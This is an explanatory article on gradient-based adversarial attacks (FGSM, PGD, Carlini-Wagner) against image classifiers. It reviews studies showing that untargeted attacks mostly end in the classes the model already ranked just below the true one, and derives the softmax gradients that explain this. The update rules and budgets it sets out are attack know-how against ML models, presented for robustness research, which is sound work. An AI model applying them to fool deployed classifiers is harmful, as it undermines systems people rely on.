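# Why gradient-based adversarial examples tend to land in a few high-probability wrong classes

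## How classifiers assign probabilities and how gradient attacks change them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Many attacks are gradient-based, meaning they calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output, then shift all the pixels in the directions that make an error more likely. The attacker often has no particular wrong class in mind, but the classifier still tends to assign the altered image to one of the few wrong classes it had already rated most likely, often with high confidence. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers tested between 2016 and 2023.

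### Logits, softmax and the clean ranking

An image classifier computes one raw score for every class it can recognise. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which much of this research relies, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it returns 1,000 scores per image. These scores are the logits. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, and $y$ for the true class, the correct label of the image. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

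$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

Take a classifier with only four classes and an image that it gets right:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
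| True class | 6 | 403.4 | 0.934 |
| A | 3 | 20.1 | 0.047 |
| B | 2 | 7.4 | 0.017 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so ranking them by logit or by probability gives the same order. The clean ranking is the order on the unperturbed image, which here is the true class, then A, B and C. The runner-up class is the wrong class with the highest probability, in this case A.

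Softmax does change the spacing between classes. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a class whose logit is one point higher always gets about 2.7 times the probability. The three wrong classes share a probability of about 0.066. A leads B by one point and C by three, so it gets 71% of that probability, while B gets 26% and C less than 4%. When a classifier is confident in the true class, the probabilities of the wrong classes can still be very unequal, even though all of them look negligible next to 0.934.

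### Budgets, targets and access

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size $\delta$ may have, usually measured with the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$. Under this norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and papers that rescale them to between 0 and 1 write the budget as a fraction. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to budgets of at most 16 out of 255, because people see such changes as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

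Another common measure is the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest change little. In *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) used limits of 8/255 for the max norm and about 12.27 for the $\ell_2$ norm. Their images have 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 12.2, close to their $\ell_2$ limit.

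An untargeted attack succeeds if the model puts the image in any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model puts it in a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. In the four-class example, A, B and C all count as success for an untargeted attack, but only C does for an attack targeting C. Either kind of attack can fail. The procedure always returns an image, but the model may still classify it correctly, so *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sometimes uses the term "candidate adversarial image".

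Gradient attacks need white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, because computing the exact gradient requires both. An attacker who lacks this access to the model they want to fool, called the victim model, can use the gradients of a different model, called the surrogate model, to make the adversarial example. The example transfers if it also fools the victim model. In a white-box attack, the surrogate and victim are the same model.

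### Two ways to measure how wrong the model is

The attacker needs a number that grows as the model gets closer to an error and that responds smoothly to the pixels. Counting errors will not do, because the count stays at zero until the moment the classification flips, and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give the two usual substitutes. The first is the cross-entropy loss, which is also the standard loss for training classifiers:

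$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true logit:

$$L_{margin} = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

For the clean image in the example, the cross-entropy is 0.068 and the margin loss is 3 − 6 = −3. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's logit to 4 and raises A's to 4.5, without changing B's or C's. The true class's probability is now 0.357 and A's is 0.588. The cross-entropy has risen to 1.03 and the margin loss to +0.5, and the model classifies the image as A.

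Only the margin loss has a fixed threshold, zero, above which the model is wrong and below which it is right. With more than two classes, no single value of the cross-entropy separates right predictions from wrong ones. For example, the classifier is right if it gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, but wrong if it gives the true class 0.4 and class A 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.916 in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the true class.

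Attackers use both losses. Gowal and colleagues found that they perform about equally well on most models, though the margin loss is sometimes slightly better. This is plausible because when one wrong logit is far above all the others, the logarithm of the sum is almost exactly that logit, so the two losses nearly coincide.

### One gradient step

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

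$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the cross-entropy loss $L$. The attacker then uses backpropagation, as training does for the network's weights, to compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which describes how the loss depends on each pixel value. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, and the attacker changes each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that would raise the loss.

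When the gradient magnitudes are discarded, a pixel with a gradient of 0.02 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.8. The max norm limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less does not let another move more. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, moving every pixel to its limit would therefore be the best possible attack.

Linearity also explains why such small changes are enough. If a quantity depends linearly on $n$ pixel values, with an average sensitivity of $m$ per value, a perturbation of this kind changes it by $\varepsilon m n$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small because $n$ is huge. For the images above, with 150,528 values and a budget of 8/255, suppose the gap between A's logit and the true logit has an average sensitivity of 0.0007 (an invented figure). Shifting every value by the full budget in A's favor changes the gap by about 3.3, more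 than the true class's 3-point lead. Random noise of the same size changes the gap far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

The best-known adversarial example is an FGSM result from December 2014. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step with $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two images look the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the perturbation is too small to store in a standard PNG file with 8 bits per value.

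The cross-entropy loss rose from 0.55 to at least about 4.9, because "panda" and the other 998 classes shared the remaining 0.7% of the probability. The attack lowered the probability of "panda" without targeting "gibbon". When the network received the perturbation alone, its top class was "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation was not simply a faint image of a gibbon. The published figure gives only the top class for each image, so it does not show whether "gibbon" was already the runner-up on the clean photograph. The example shows a confident error, but it is not evidence that the clean ranking predicts the wrong class an attack will produce.

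FGSM uses the gradient computed at the clean image, which becomes less accurate the further the attack moves from that image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al.) reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet with perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255, so a budget sixteen times as large made little difference.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* under the name "basic iterative method". The version that became standard is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. With $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection, each step is

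$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

and the whole attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting image. The basic iterative method starts from the clean image, while PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the current image through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels.
3. Take the sign of every entry, multiply by $\alpha$, and add the result to the current image.
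4. Project: if the new image lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest image inside.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of steps, or at the first image that the model misclassifies.

The projection is simple under the max norm because it treats each pixel value separately. If a value is 120 on the clean image and the budget is 8, it can range from 112 to 128. With a step size of 1, eight upward steps bring the value to 128. A ninth would make it 129, so the projection sets it back to 128. A value of 250 has less room to increase because it cannot exceed 255. If the gradient changes sign, later steps move the value back. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length fits the budget. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and, for a budget of 8, ten steps. Gowal and colleagues give a tenth of the budget as a typical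 step size, though they could always find better settings for the models they tested.

The name causes some confusion, because an untargeted attack climbs. Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as descent on the *negative* loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss itself. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), has PGD minimising the loss. That description fits a targeted attack, which does go downhill: the attacker puts the chosen class $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it,

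$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, t)\right)\right)$$

The superscript $t$ counts steps, while the $t$ inside the loss is the target class. The update lowers the cross-entropy for the target class, which raises that class's probability.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the outcome of PGD depends on its starting point, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the final values for any given image were close together. But the perturbed images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. An image therefore has many different perturbations that raise the loss by about the same amount.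 These loss values don't show whether the perturbations lead to the same wrong class, because a high cross-entropy means only that the true class has lost its probability, and any of the other classes may have gained it.

### An error without a chosen destination

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* notes that FGSM and the basic iterative method only raise the loss of the correct class, which on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. To get more interesting errors, such as a dog classified as an airplane, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability on the clean image, which would be C in the four-class example.

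The remote classes are therefore not out of reach. NIST even defines adversarial examples by the attacker's ability to move a sample into an arbitrary class, often with a minimal perturbation. Aiming at an unlikely class can also be the more effective way to cause an error of any kind. Against a normally trained Inception v3, another Google classifier, with a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that the basic iterative method left 25.9% of ImageNet images correctly classified, and the iterative attack on the least likely class only 0.7%. (These figures count the images that left the true class, which is not the same as the number that arrived at the target.)

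Yet when the attacker doesn't choose a target class, the attack seldom ends in an unlikely one. Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that successful iterative attacks mostly end in one of the wrong classes that the model ranks highest as the attack proceeds. The only label in the untargeted formulas is $y$, the class to move away from, which raises the question of why the final class is so often predictable.

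## Which wrong classes the attacks reach

Kurakin and colleagues made their remark about sled dogs in passing and gave no count. They thought plain untargeted attacks were good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and easy to tell apart. Later researchers counted, and their results bear on two claims that the remark combines.

One claim is about the individual image: the wrong class that the attack reaches already ranks high in that image's clean ranking. The other is about the class: images with the same true class mostly end in the same few wrong classes. Either can hold without the other. Suppose that the runner-up is "malamute" for one photograph of a husky, "dogsled" for another and "snowplough" for a third, and that every attack ends in the runner-up. The clean ranking then predicts every error, although huskies as a class have no favourite destination. Or suppose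 that an attack sends every husky to a class that ranks fortieth on each photograph. Huskies now share a destination that the clean ranking would not have predicted. (Universal perturbations, which push images of many different classes into a few dominant labels, come close to this.)

An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes, so an attack that picked one at random would reach the highest-ranked wrong class in 0.1% of cases and one of the four highest-ranked in 0.4%. On MNIST, which has nine wrong classes, a random attack would reach each one in about 11% of cases.

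### Errors that carry over to another model

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted how often adversarial examples landed in each wrong class. They started from the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. Five of the classifiers were convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two were vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). Each model served in turn as the surrogate, with the other six as victims.

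They used two attacks. One was PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 38/255. The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and instead minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a loss on the logits. For a target class $t$ that loss is

$$f = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part of the loss is the highest other logit minus the target's logit. With $\kappa$ = 20, as in the paper, the loss stops falling only when the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 20.

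Both attacks therefore aim at a specific class. The adversarial examples came from an earlier experiment, described by Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They drew a wrong class at random as the target, and if the attack failed they drew another, up to five times per image. After every step of the attack, they ran the current image through the other six models. They counted a transfer if one of those models assigned it any wrong class, and they saved the example that transferred with the smallest perturbation.

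The two attacks produced 289,244 transferred examples, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini-Wagner. There were about 1.6 million chances to transfer across 42 ordered pairs of models and both attacks, so roughly 18% succeeded. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the class the victim model wrongly predicted had ranked in the top 3 for the unperturbed image in 59.6% of cases, and in the top 5 in 71.1%.

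The "top 3" and "top 5" include the true class, which ranks first on every one of these images, so they cover only the two and four most probable wrong classes. This makes the result stronger, since about three fifths of the errors fell in the top two of 999 wrong classes. The paper's running text gives the top-5 count as 215,717 and calls it approximately 71%, but 215,717 is 74.6% of 289,244. The tables are the better guide because their percentages are consistent, with 71.1% overall, 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner.

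The two attacks hardly differ, but the models do. The tables break the results down by model for the two largest branches of ImageNet's classes, organisms and artifacts:

| Model | Organisms, top 3 | Organisms, top 5 | Artifacts, top 3 | Artifacts, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.0% | 86.8% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.5% | 75.4% | 58.7% | 71.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.3% | 75.3% | 60.5% | 71.5% |
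| ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 69.2% |
| VGG-16 | 56.1% | 68.7% | 52.9% | 66.0% |
| ViT-Large | 52.4% | 62.0% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| ViT-Base | 45.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% | 56.2% |

The pattern appears in all seven models, and it is weakest in the two transformers, the newest designs in the group. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the 71% figure may not hold for the vision models of 2026.

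These numbers come from attacks that pushed the surrogate towards a random class, not from untargeted attacks, but the random targets cannot explain the result. A randomly drawn class has a 0.4% chance of being one of the four leading wrong classes, and even five draws raise that only to about 2%. If anything, pushing towards a random class should scatter the errors. Yet the victim models mostly predicted a class they already ranked highly, which suggests that the victim's own ranking matters more than the attacker's target, at least for examples that transfer from one model to another.

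Saving the smallest perturbation probably works in the opposite direction. The saved image comes from about the point where the victim model first misclassifies it, so its new class is likely to be one that was ranked close behind the true class. If the attack had continued, some of these images might have reached lower-ranked classes. The effect of the budget is harder to assess. Ozbulak and colleagues chose 38/255, more than twice the 16/255 limit that Kurakin and colleagues used, to get many transfers. But because they kept the smallest successful perturbation, many of the saved examples may use much less than the full budget.

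The 19,025 images make up 38% of the validation set and exclude every photograph that AlexNet misclassified. The figures therefore describe images that are easy to classify and may not hold for the harder 62%.

### Untargeted attacks on a known model

*Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, a smaller 2021 study by Jung, Akhtar and Hassan at the University of Western Australia, avoids several of these complications. They ran 16 untargeted gradient attacks with white-box access against four ImageNet classifiers: VGG16, ResNet50, Inception v3 and MobileNet, a light network for phones. The attacks were versions of seven methods under different norms, including PGD, the basic iterative method, the single-step gradient method and DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and moves towards it. Attacks with a max-norm budget could change each pixel value by at most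 8 out of 255. The researchers used 1,000 images that all four models classified correctly, for a total of 64,000 runs, and recorded for each run how highly the model had ranked the final class on the clean image.

| Rank of the final class on the clean image | Share of all runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (runner-up) | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 3.6% |
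| 6 to 1,000 | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 (still correct) | 4.7% | |

The right-hand column shows the results recalculated without the failed runs. 77% of the errors fall in the top 5 and 68% in the top 3, somewhat above the 71% and 60% in the transfer study. The results are close given how much the two experiments differ in models, budgets and method, so the pattern is unlikely to depend on the random targets or the large budget.

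This is also the most direct evidence about the runner-up. The image ended in the clean runner-up class in slightly more than half of the runs, about 500 times as often as expected by chance and more than four times as often as it ended in the third-ranked class. But in more than a fifth of the runs, it ended outside the top 5.

A photograph of a pair of jeans shows the pattern most clearly. The second most probable class for the clean image was "miniskirt", at 1.02%, and after a PGD attack the model classified it as "miniskirt" with 99.34% confidence. Of the 64 combinations of attack and model, 63 resulted in "miniskirt" and one in "hoopskirt".

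The wrong labels varied more for most images. For two others among the first few in the set, the most common wrong label appeared only 12 and 13 times out of 64. To find the source of this variation, Jung and colleagues compared the four models under the same attack and the 16 attacks on the same model. The labels usually differed between models, but many images got the same wrong label from 15 or all 16 attacks on a given model. They concluded that the model influences which wrong class an image ends up in more than the attack algorithm does. They added that all 16 algorithms use gradients, so they may be too similar to produce very different labels.

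That is to be expected if attacks tend towards the runner-up. Two models can both classify a photograph correctly but rank different wrong classes second, and attacks on them would then tend to produce different labels. The consistency was greatest for MobileNet and least for Inception v3, which was also the hardest of the four to fool (89% of the attacks on it succeeded, against 99% on MobileNet). The pairs of attacks that least often produced the same wrong label also often involved Inception v3. The published rank shares pool all models and attacks, so they do not show whether attacks on Inception v3 reach the runner-up less often, though that seems likely.

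The sample of 1,000 images is another limitation. In the earlier of their two papers, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the share of successful transfers differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws. They did not run the same test on which wrong classes the attacks reached, but small differences between studies of this size deserve little weight.

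### A ranking that moves with the attack

The finding of Yang and colleagues that iterative attacks favour the highest-ranked wrong classes rests on a measurement that resembles these rank shares and is easy to confuse with them. They ran the basic iterative method against VGG16 and ResNet50 with white-box access. At each step $t$ they took the $n$ wrong classes with the highest logits at the step before, a set that can be written $T_n^{t-1}$, and counted how often the model's answer belonged to it:

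$$\text{top-}n\text{ rate at step } t = \frac{\text{number of images whose class at step } t \text{ is in } T_n^{t-1}}{\text{number of images in the test set}}$$

This rate approaches 100% as the attack proceeds, and allowing even a slightly larger $n$ raises it considerably.

However, the measure compares each step with the previous one, not with the clean image. Take the four-class example again, where the clean logits were 6 for the true class, 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Suppose that after three steps the true class has fallen to 4.5, while A has risen to 3.4 and B to 3.6. At the fourth step B rises to 4.4 and the true class drops to 4.0, so the model predicts B. The measure counts this as a success for $n$ = 1 because B was the leading wrong class one step earlier, even though it was only second among the wrong classes on the clean image.

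Once the model has settled on B, the measure also counts a success at every later step as long as B stays in front, because B is then the leading wrong class at step $t-1$ by definition. The curve also climbs partly because more attacks succeed, since the denominator contains every test image, including those the model still classifies correctly. If 400 of 1,000 images are misclassified at an early step and 390 of those are in the wrong class that led at the previous step, the rate is 39%. If all 1,000 are misclassified at a later step and 990 are in the wrong class that led at the previous step, the rate is 99%, although the share among successful attacks has risen only from 97.5% to 99%.

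So a rate near 100% means that the leading wrong class is stable from one step to the next once an attack is under way. The image does not jump among remote classes, which would have made the final class harder to predict, and an attacker can use the model's current ranking to forecast its next answer. The clean runner-up can still lose its lead early on, and the 52% reported by Jung and colleagues suggests that this happens often.

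### Destinations that a class has in common

For the claim about whole classes, Ozbulak and colleagues used WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a canine and a canine is a mammal. For each group in the hierarchy, they counted how many of the adversarial examples that started in the group also ended in it. The figures below compare some of their results with the share expected from a random choice among the 999 wrong classes.

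| Collection | Classes in it | Errors that stay inside | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 41% |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4% |
| Arachnoid | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Of the 53,294 canine examples, 45,089 (85%) were misclassified as another canine, which broadly confirms the remark about sled dogs. The new class is not necessarily a similar one, because the canine collection has 130 classes and a Chihuahua misclassified as a Great Dane counts as staying within it. The smaller collections give better evidence that errors fall in similar classes. The arachnoid collection leaves only eight other classes for a misclassified image, yet more than half of the errors fall in them.

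The effect disappears at the bottom of the table. Under attack, the model hardly ever mistakes one object in WordNet's "mechanism" category for another, presumably because a shared function does not make two objects look alike. But 63.8% of the errors on mechanisms still fall in the top 5 of the clean ranking, not far below the 71.1% for all images. The model's ranking of the classes before the attack is therefore a good predictor even where WordNet similarity is useless.

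MNIST has only ten classes, so every pair of true and wrong classes can be listed. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied untargeted FGSM to MNIST images with a budget of 0.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Budgets on MNIST are usually much larger than on photographs. The table gives the two most common wrong answers for each digit, as shares of all images of that digit.

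| True digit | Commonest wrong answer | Next commonest | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (69.1%) | 8 (8.2%) | 5.8% |
| 1 | 8 (52.4%) | 2 (12.3%) | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5 (34.1%) | 8 (20.8%) | 22.9% |
| 3 | 5 (27.2%) | 2 (19.2%) | 17.8% |
| 4 | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (11.0%) | 4.8% |
| 5 | 8 (34.1%) | 2 (14.2%) | 13.5% |
| 6 | 8 (30.7%) | 2 (21.7%) | 4.1% |
| 7 | 8 (38.5%) | 2 (31.4%) | 11.7% |
| 8 | 5 (38.0%) | 2 (20.1%) | 15.8% |
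| 9 | 2 (33.6%) | 7 (21.0%) | 0.9% |

For nine of the ten digits, the most common wrong class is 5 or 8. The only other classes in the table are 2 and 7, and 7 appears just once, as the second most common wrong class for the 9s. For 0, 1 and 4, the most common wrong class accounts for more than half of all the images. Resemblance to the true digit cannot fully explain this pattern. Most people would say that a 4 looks more like a 9 than an 8, but only 7.9% of the 4s became 9s.

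The wrong class also depends on the strength of the perturbation. Wei and colleagues scaled up the same perturbation in stages on one image of a 1. The model still classified it as a 1 at 0.05, but as a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. Scaling the perturbation moved the image in a straight line, through the region of one wrong class and into that of another. Any statement about where an attack ends therefore has to include the perturbation budget, and figures for different budgets may differ.

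The model was also far less confident in these errors than in the miniskirt. At a budget of 0.2, the average entropy of its output for the errors, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, was 3.27 bits. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits, reached when each has a probability of 10%. After a single large step, the probabilities were therefore nearly equal, and the 8 was only slightly more probable than the other classes.

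The most common wrong classes were different with another attack and model. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) used untargeted PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3. They reported that 39.3% of zeros became sixes and 39.5% of sevens became threes, compared with 3.7% and 4.7% in the earlier experiment. They suspected that the attack reuses existing strokes, because when they trained a generator to draw what each layer of the network represented, the false 6 kept most of the original 0 and the false 3 looked like a bent 7. This explanation fits their two cases reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why most zeros became fives in the earlier experiment.

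In both experiments, attacked images of a given digit tend to land in a few wrong classes. Those classes depend on the model, the attack and the budget, but the two studies differ in all three, so their results don't show which mattered most. Neither study reports how the model ranked the classes for each image before the attack, so the MNIST figures support the claim about classes but are not evidence for or against the claim about individual images.

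### Whether a near-miss counts as a success

If most errors go to the next most probable classes, and many of those are similar to the true class, an attack's success rate may overstate the security threat. Ozbulak and colleagues raised this objection in their conclusion. They argued that researchers study adversarial examples because of the threat to security, and that a model mistaking one brown dog for another poses little danger compared with a self-driving car misreading a road sign. They considered a large share of the untargeted successes on ImageNet "plausible misclassifications" and said that anyone who evaluates attacks there should take the class hierarchy into account.

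Their companion paper adds some support. Ozbulak and colleagues exposed the same 19,025 images to uniform noise, Gaussian noise and changes of contrast, all within the attacks' limit of 38/255. Even without gradients, these changes altered the predicted label of 9,615 images, about half, on at least one of the seven models. Attacks also transferred most easily on these images. The best simple warning sign was a runner-up class whose probability on the clean image was close to the top class's. The closer the two were, the more often PGD examples transferred (a correlation of 0.58) and the smaller the perturbation they needed (a correlation of −0.64 with its $\ell_2$ length). Some of an attack's apparent strength evidently comes from the model having given two classes similar probabilities before the attack.

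If mistaking one canine for another did not count as a success, only 8,205 of the 53,294 reported successes on canine images would remain. If wrong classes from the model's top 5 for the clean image did not count, the total number of successes across all images would fall by 71%.

Kurakin and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires only an error, not a particular wrong class. The attack tests whether the label stays the same when the image does not visibly change, so changing the label from husky to malamute is a failure, just as changing it to airplane is. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also counts confusing two breeds in clean photographs as a full error, and it would be strange to use a looser standard under attack.

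Similarity also doesn't track harm very well. Two mushrooms can be neighbours in any hierarchy even if only one is safe to eat, while many absurd confusions would have no consequences. Treating near-misses as less serious would require a table of how much harm each confusion does in the given application. WordNet is a poor substitute because it was made for a different purpose. Ozbulak and colleagues concede much of this. They say that the answer depends on the context of the evaluation, and they leave open how to measure similarity between classes.

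The reply seems right that a success rate counting every error is the proper measure of whether a model keeps its answer under small changes. The objection also seems right that this rate is a bad measure of what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker who needs a stop sign to become a speed limit gains little from a high rate of errors whose class they didn't choose. Publishing the final class's rank on the clean input next to the success rate, as Jung and colleagues did, would address this. Anyone who runs an untargeted attack already has the data to do so.

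## How the loss gradient favours the most probable wrong classes

The formula for an untargeted attack includes only the true class's label, but softmax probabilities sum to one, so lowering the true class's probability raises the total probability of the other classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss distributes this increase very unevenly, favouring the wrong classes that are already most probable.

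### The weight of each wrong class

Raising one logit raises the probability of its own class and lowers all the others. An appendix to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) derives the rates from the softmax formula:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i\,p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, so its derivative with respect to any logit is the derivative of $p_y$ multiplied by $-1/p_y$. The factor $p_y$ cancels, which leaves

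$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) sums this up as "prediction - target". Each derivative is the predicted probability of a class minus its target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others.

The pixels affect the loss only through the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is therefore, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it,

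$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j$$

Here $\nabla_x z_j$ is the logit gradient of class $j$, the direction in pixel space that raises the logit of $j$ fastest. Since $1-p_y$ is the sum of all the wrong classes' probabilities, the first term splits into one piece for each wrong class, and each piece joins the matching term of the sum:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

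Each term is a direction that would bring one wrong class closer to overtaking the true class, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves the same formula in slightly different notation.

In the four-class example, A therefore gets 70.5% of the total weight, B 25.9% and C 3.5%. On ImageNet the same rule applies to 999 wrong classes, most of which have almost no probability and so almost no weight.

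These shares do not depend on how confident the model is in the true class. Dividing each weight by the total gives

$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k}}$$

which is a softmax over the wrong classes alone. If the true logit were 16 instead of 6, the whole gradient would be about 20,000 times smaller, but A would still get 70.5% of the weight. PGD would also take the same step, because the sign function discards the overall size of the gradient. Pang and colleagues show that this holds for the $\ell_2$ norm too, where the best step has a fixed length and only its direction depends on the gradient.

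This breaks down when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every pixel value, so PGD on the cross-entropy loss had no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, was enough to make the attack work again. (It also evens out the shares, since dividing logits is the same as raising the temperature.)

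The sign function may strengthen the bias towards A. At each pixel, PGD adds up the contributions of all the wrong classes and then takes the sign of the total. If those contributions were equally large before weighting, A's 70.5% of the weight would determine the sign at every pixel, even where the contributions of B and C had the opposite sign. Real contributions differ in size from pixel to pixel, so the effect is less extreme.

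### Why a small lead grows

The weights change after every step because the probabilities do. An idealised model shows where this leads. Suppose that the logit gradients of all the classes have the same length, are at right angles to one another and stay the same throughout the attack. Moving the image along one of them then changes only that class's logit. A small step along the loss gradient raises each wrong logit by $s\,p_j$ and lowers the true logit by $s(1-p_y)$, where $s$ depends on the step size and the length of the logit gradients. The lead of A over B changes by

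$$\Delta(z_A - z_B) = s\,(p_A - p_B)$$

A's lead over B grows as long as A is more probable. A larger lead means a larger difference in probability relative to the total weight, so the next step of similar size widens the lead more.

The table follows the four-class example through four steps. Each step is sized to lower the true class's logit by one point, so the wrong classes' logits rise by one point in total, split according to their shares.

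| Steps taken | True logit | A | B | C | A's share of the weight | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 70.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.71 | 2.26 | 0.04 | 79.3% | 1.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.50 | 2.45 | 0.06 | 87.7% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.07 | 93.9% | 2.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.31 | 2.62 | 0.07 | 97.4% | 3.70 |

The model misclassifies the image as A after the second step. By the fourth, A gets nearly all the weight, although the attacker never chose it as a target. Recomputing the gradient at each step accounts for part of this. A single step four times as large, as in FGSM, would use only the shares from the clean image and leave A 2.78 points ahead of B instead of 3.70.

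B's logit is also bounded above. With infinitely small steps, $e^{-z_j}$ falls at the same rate for every wrong class, so the difference between $e^{-z_B}$ and $e^{-z_A}$ stays at its initial value of 0.086. Even if A's logit rose without limit, B's could never pass 2.46, a total gain of less than half a point.

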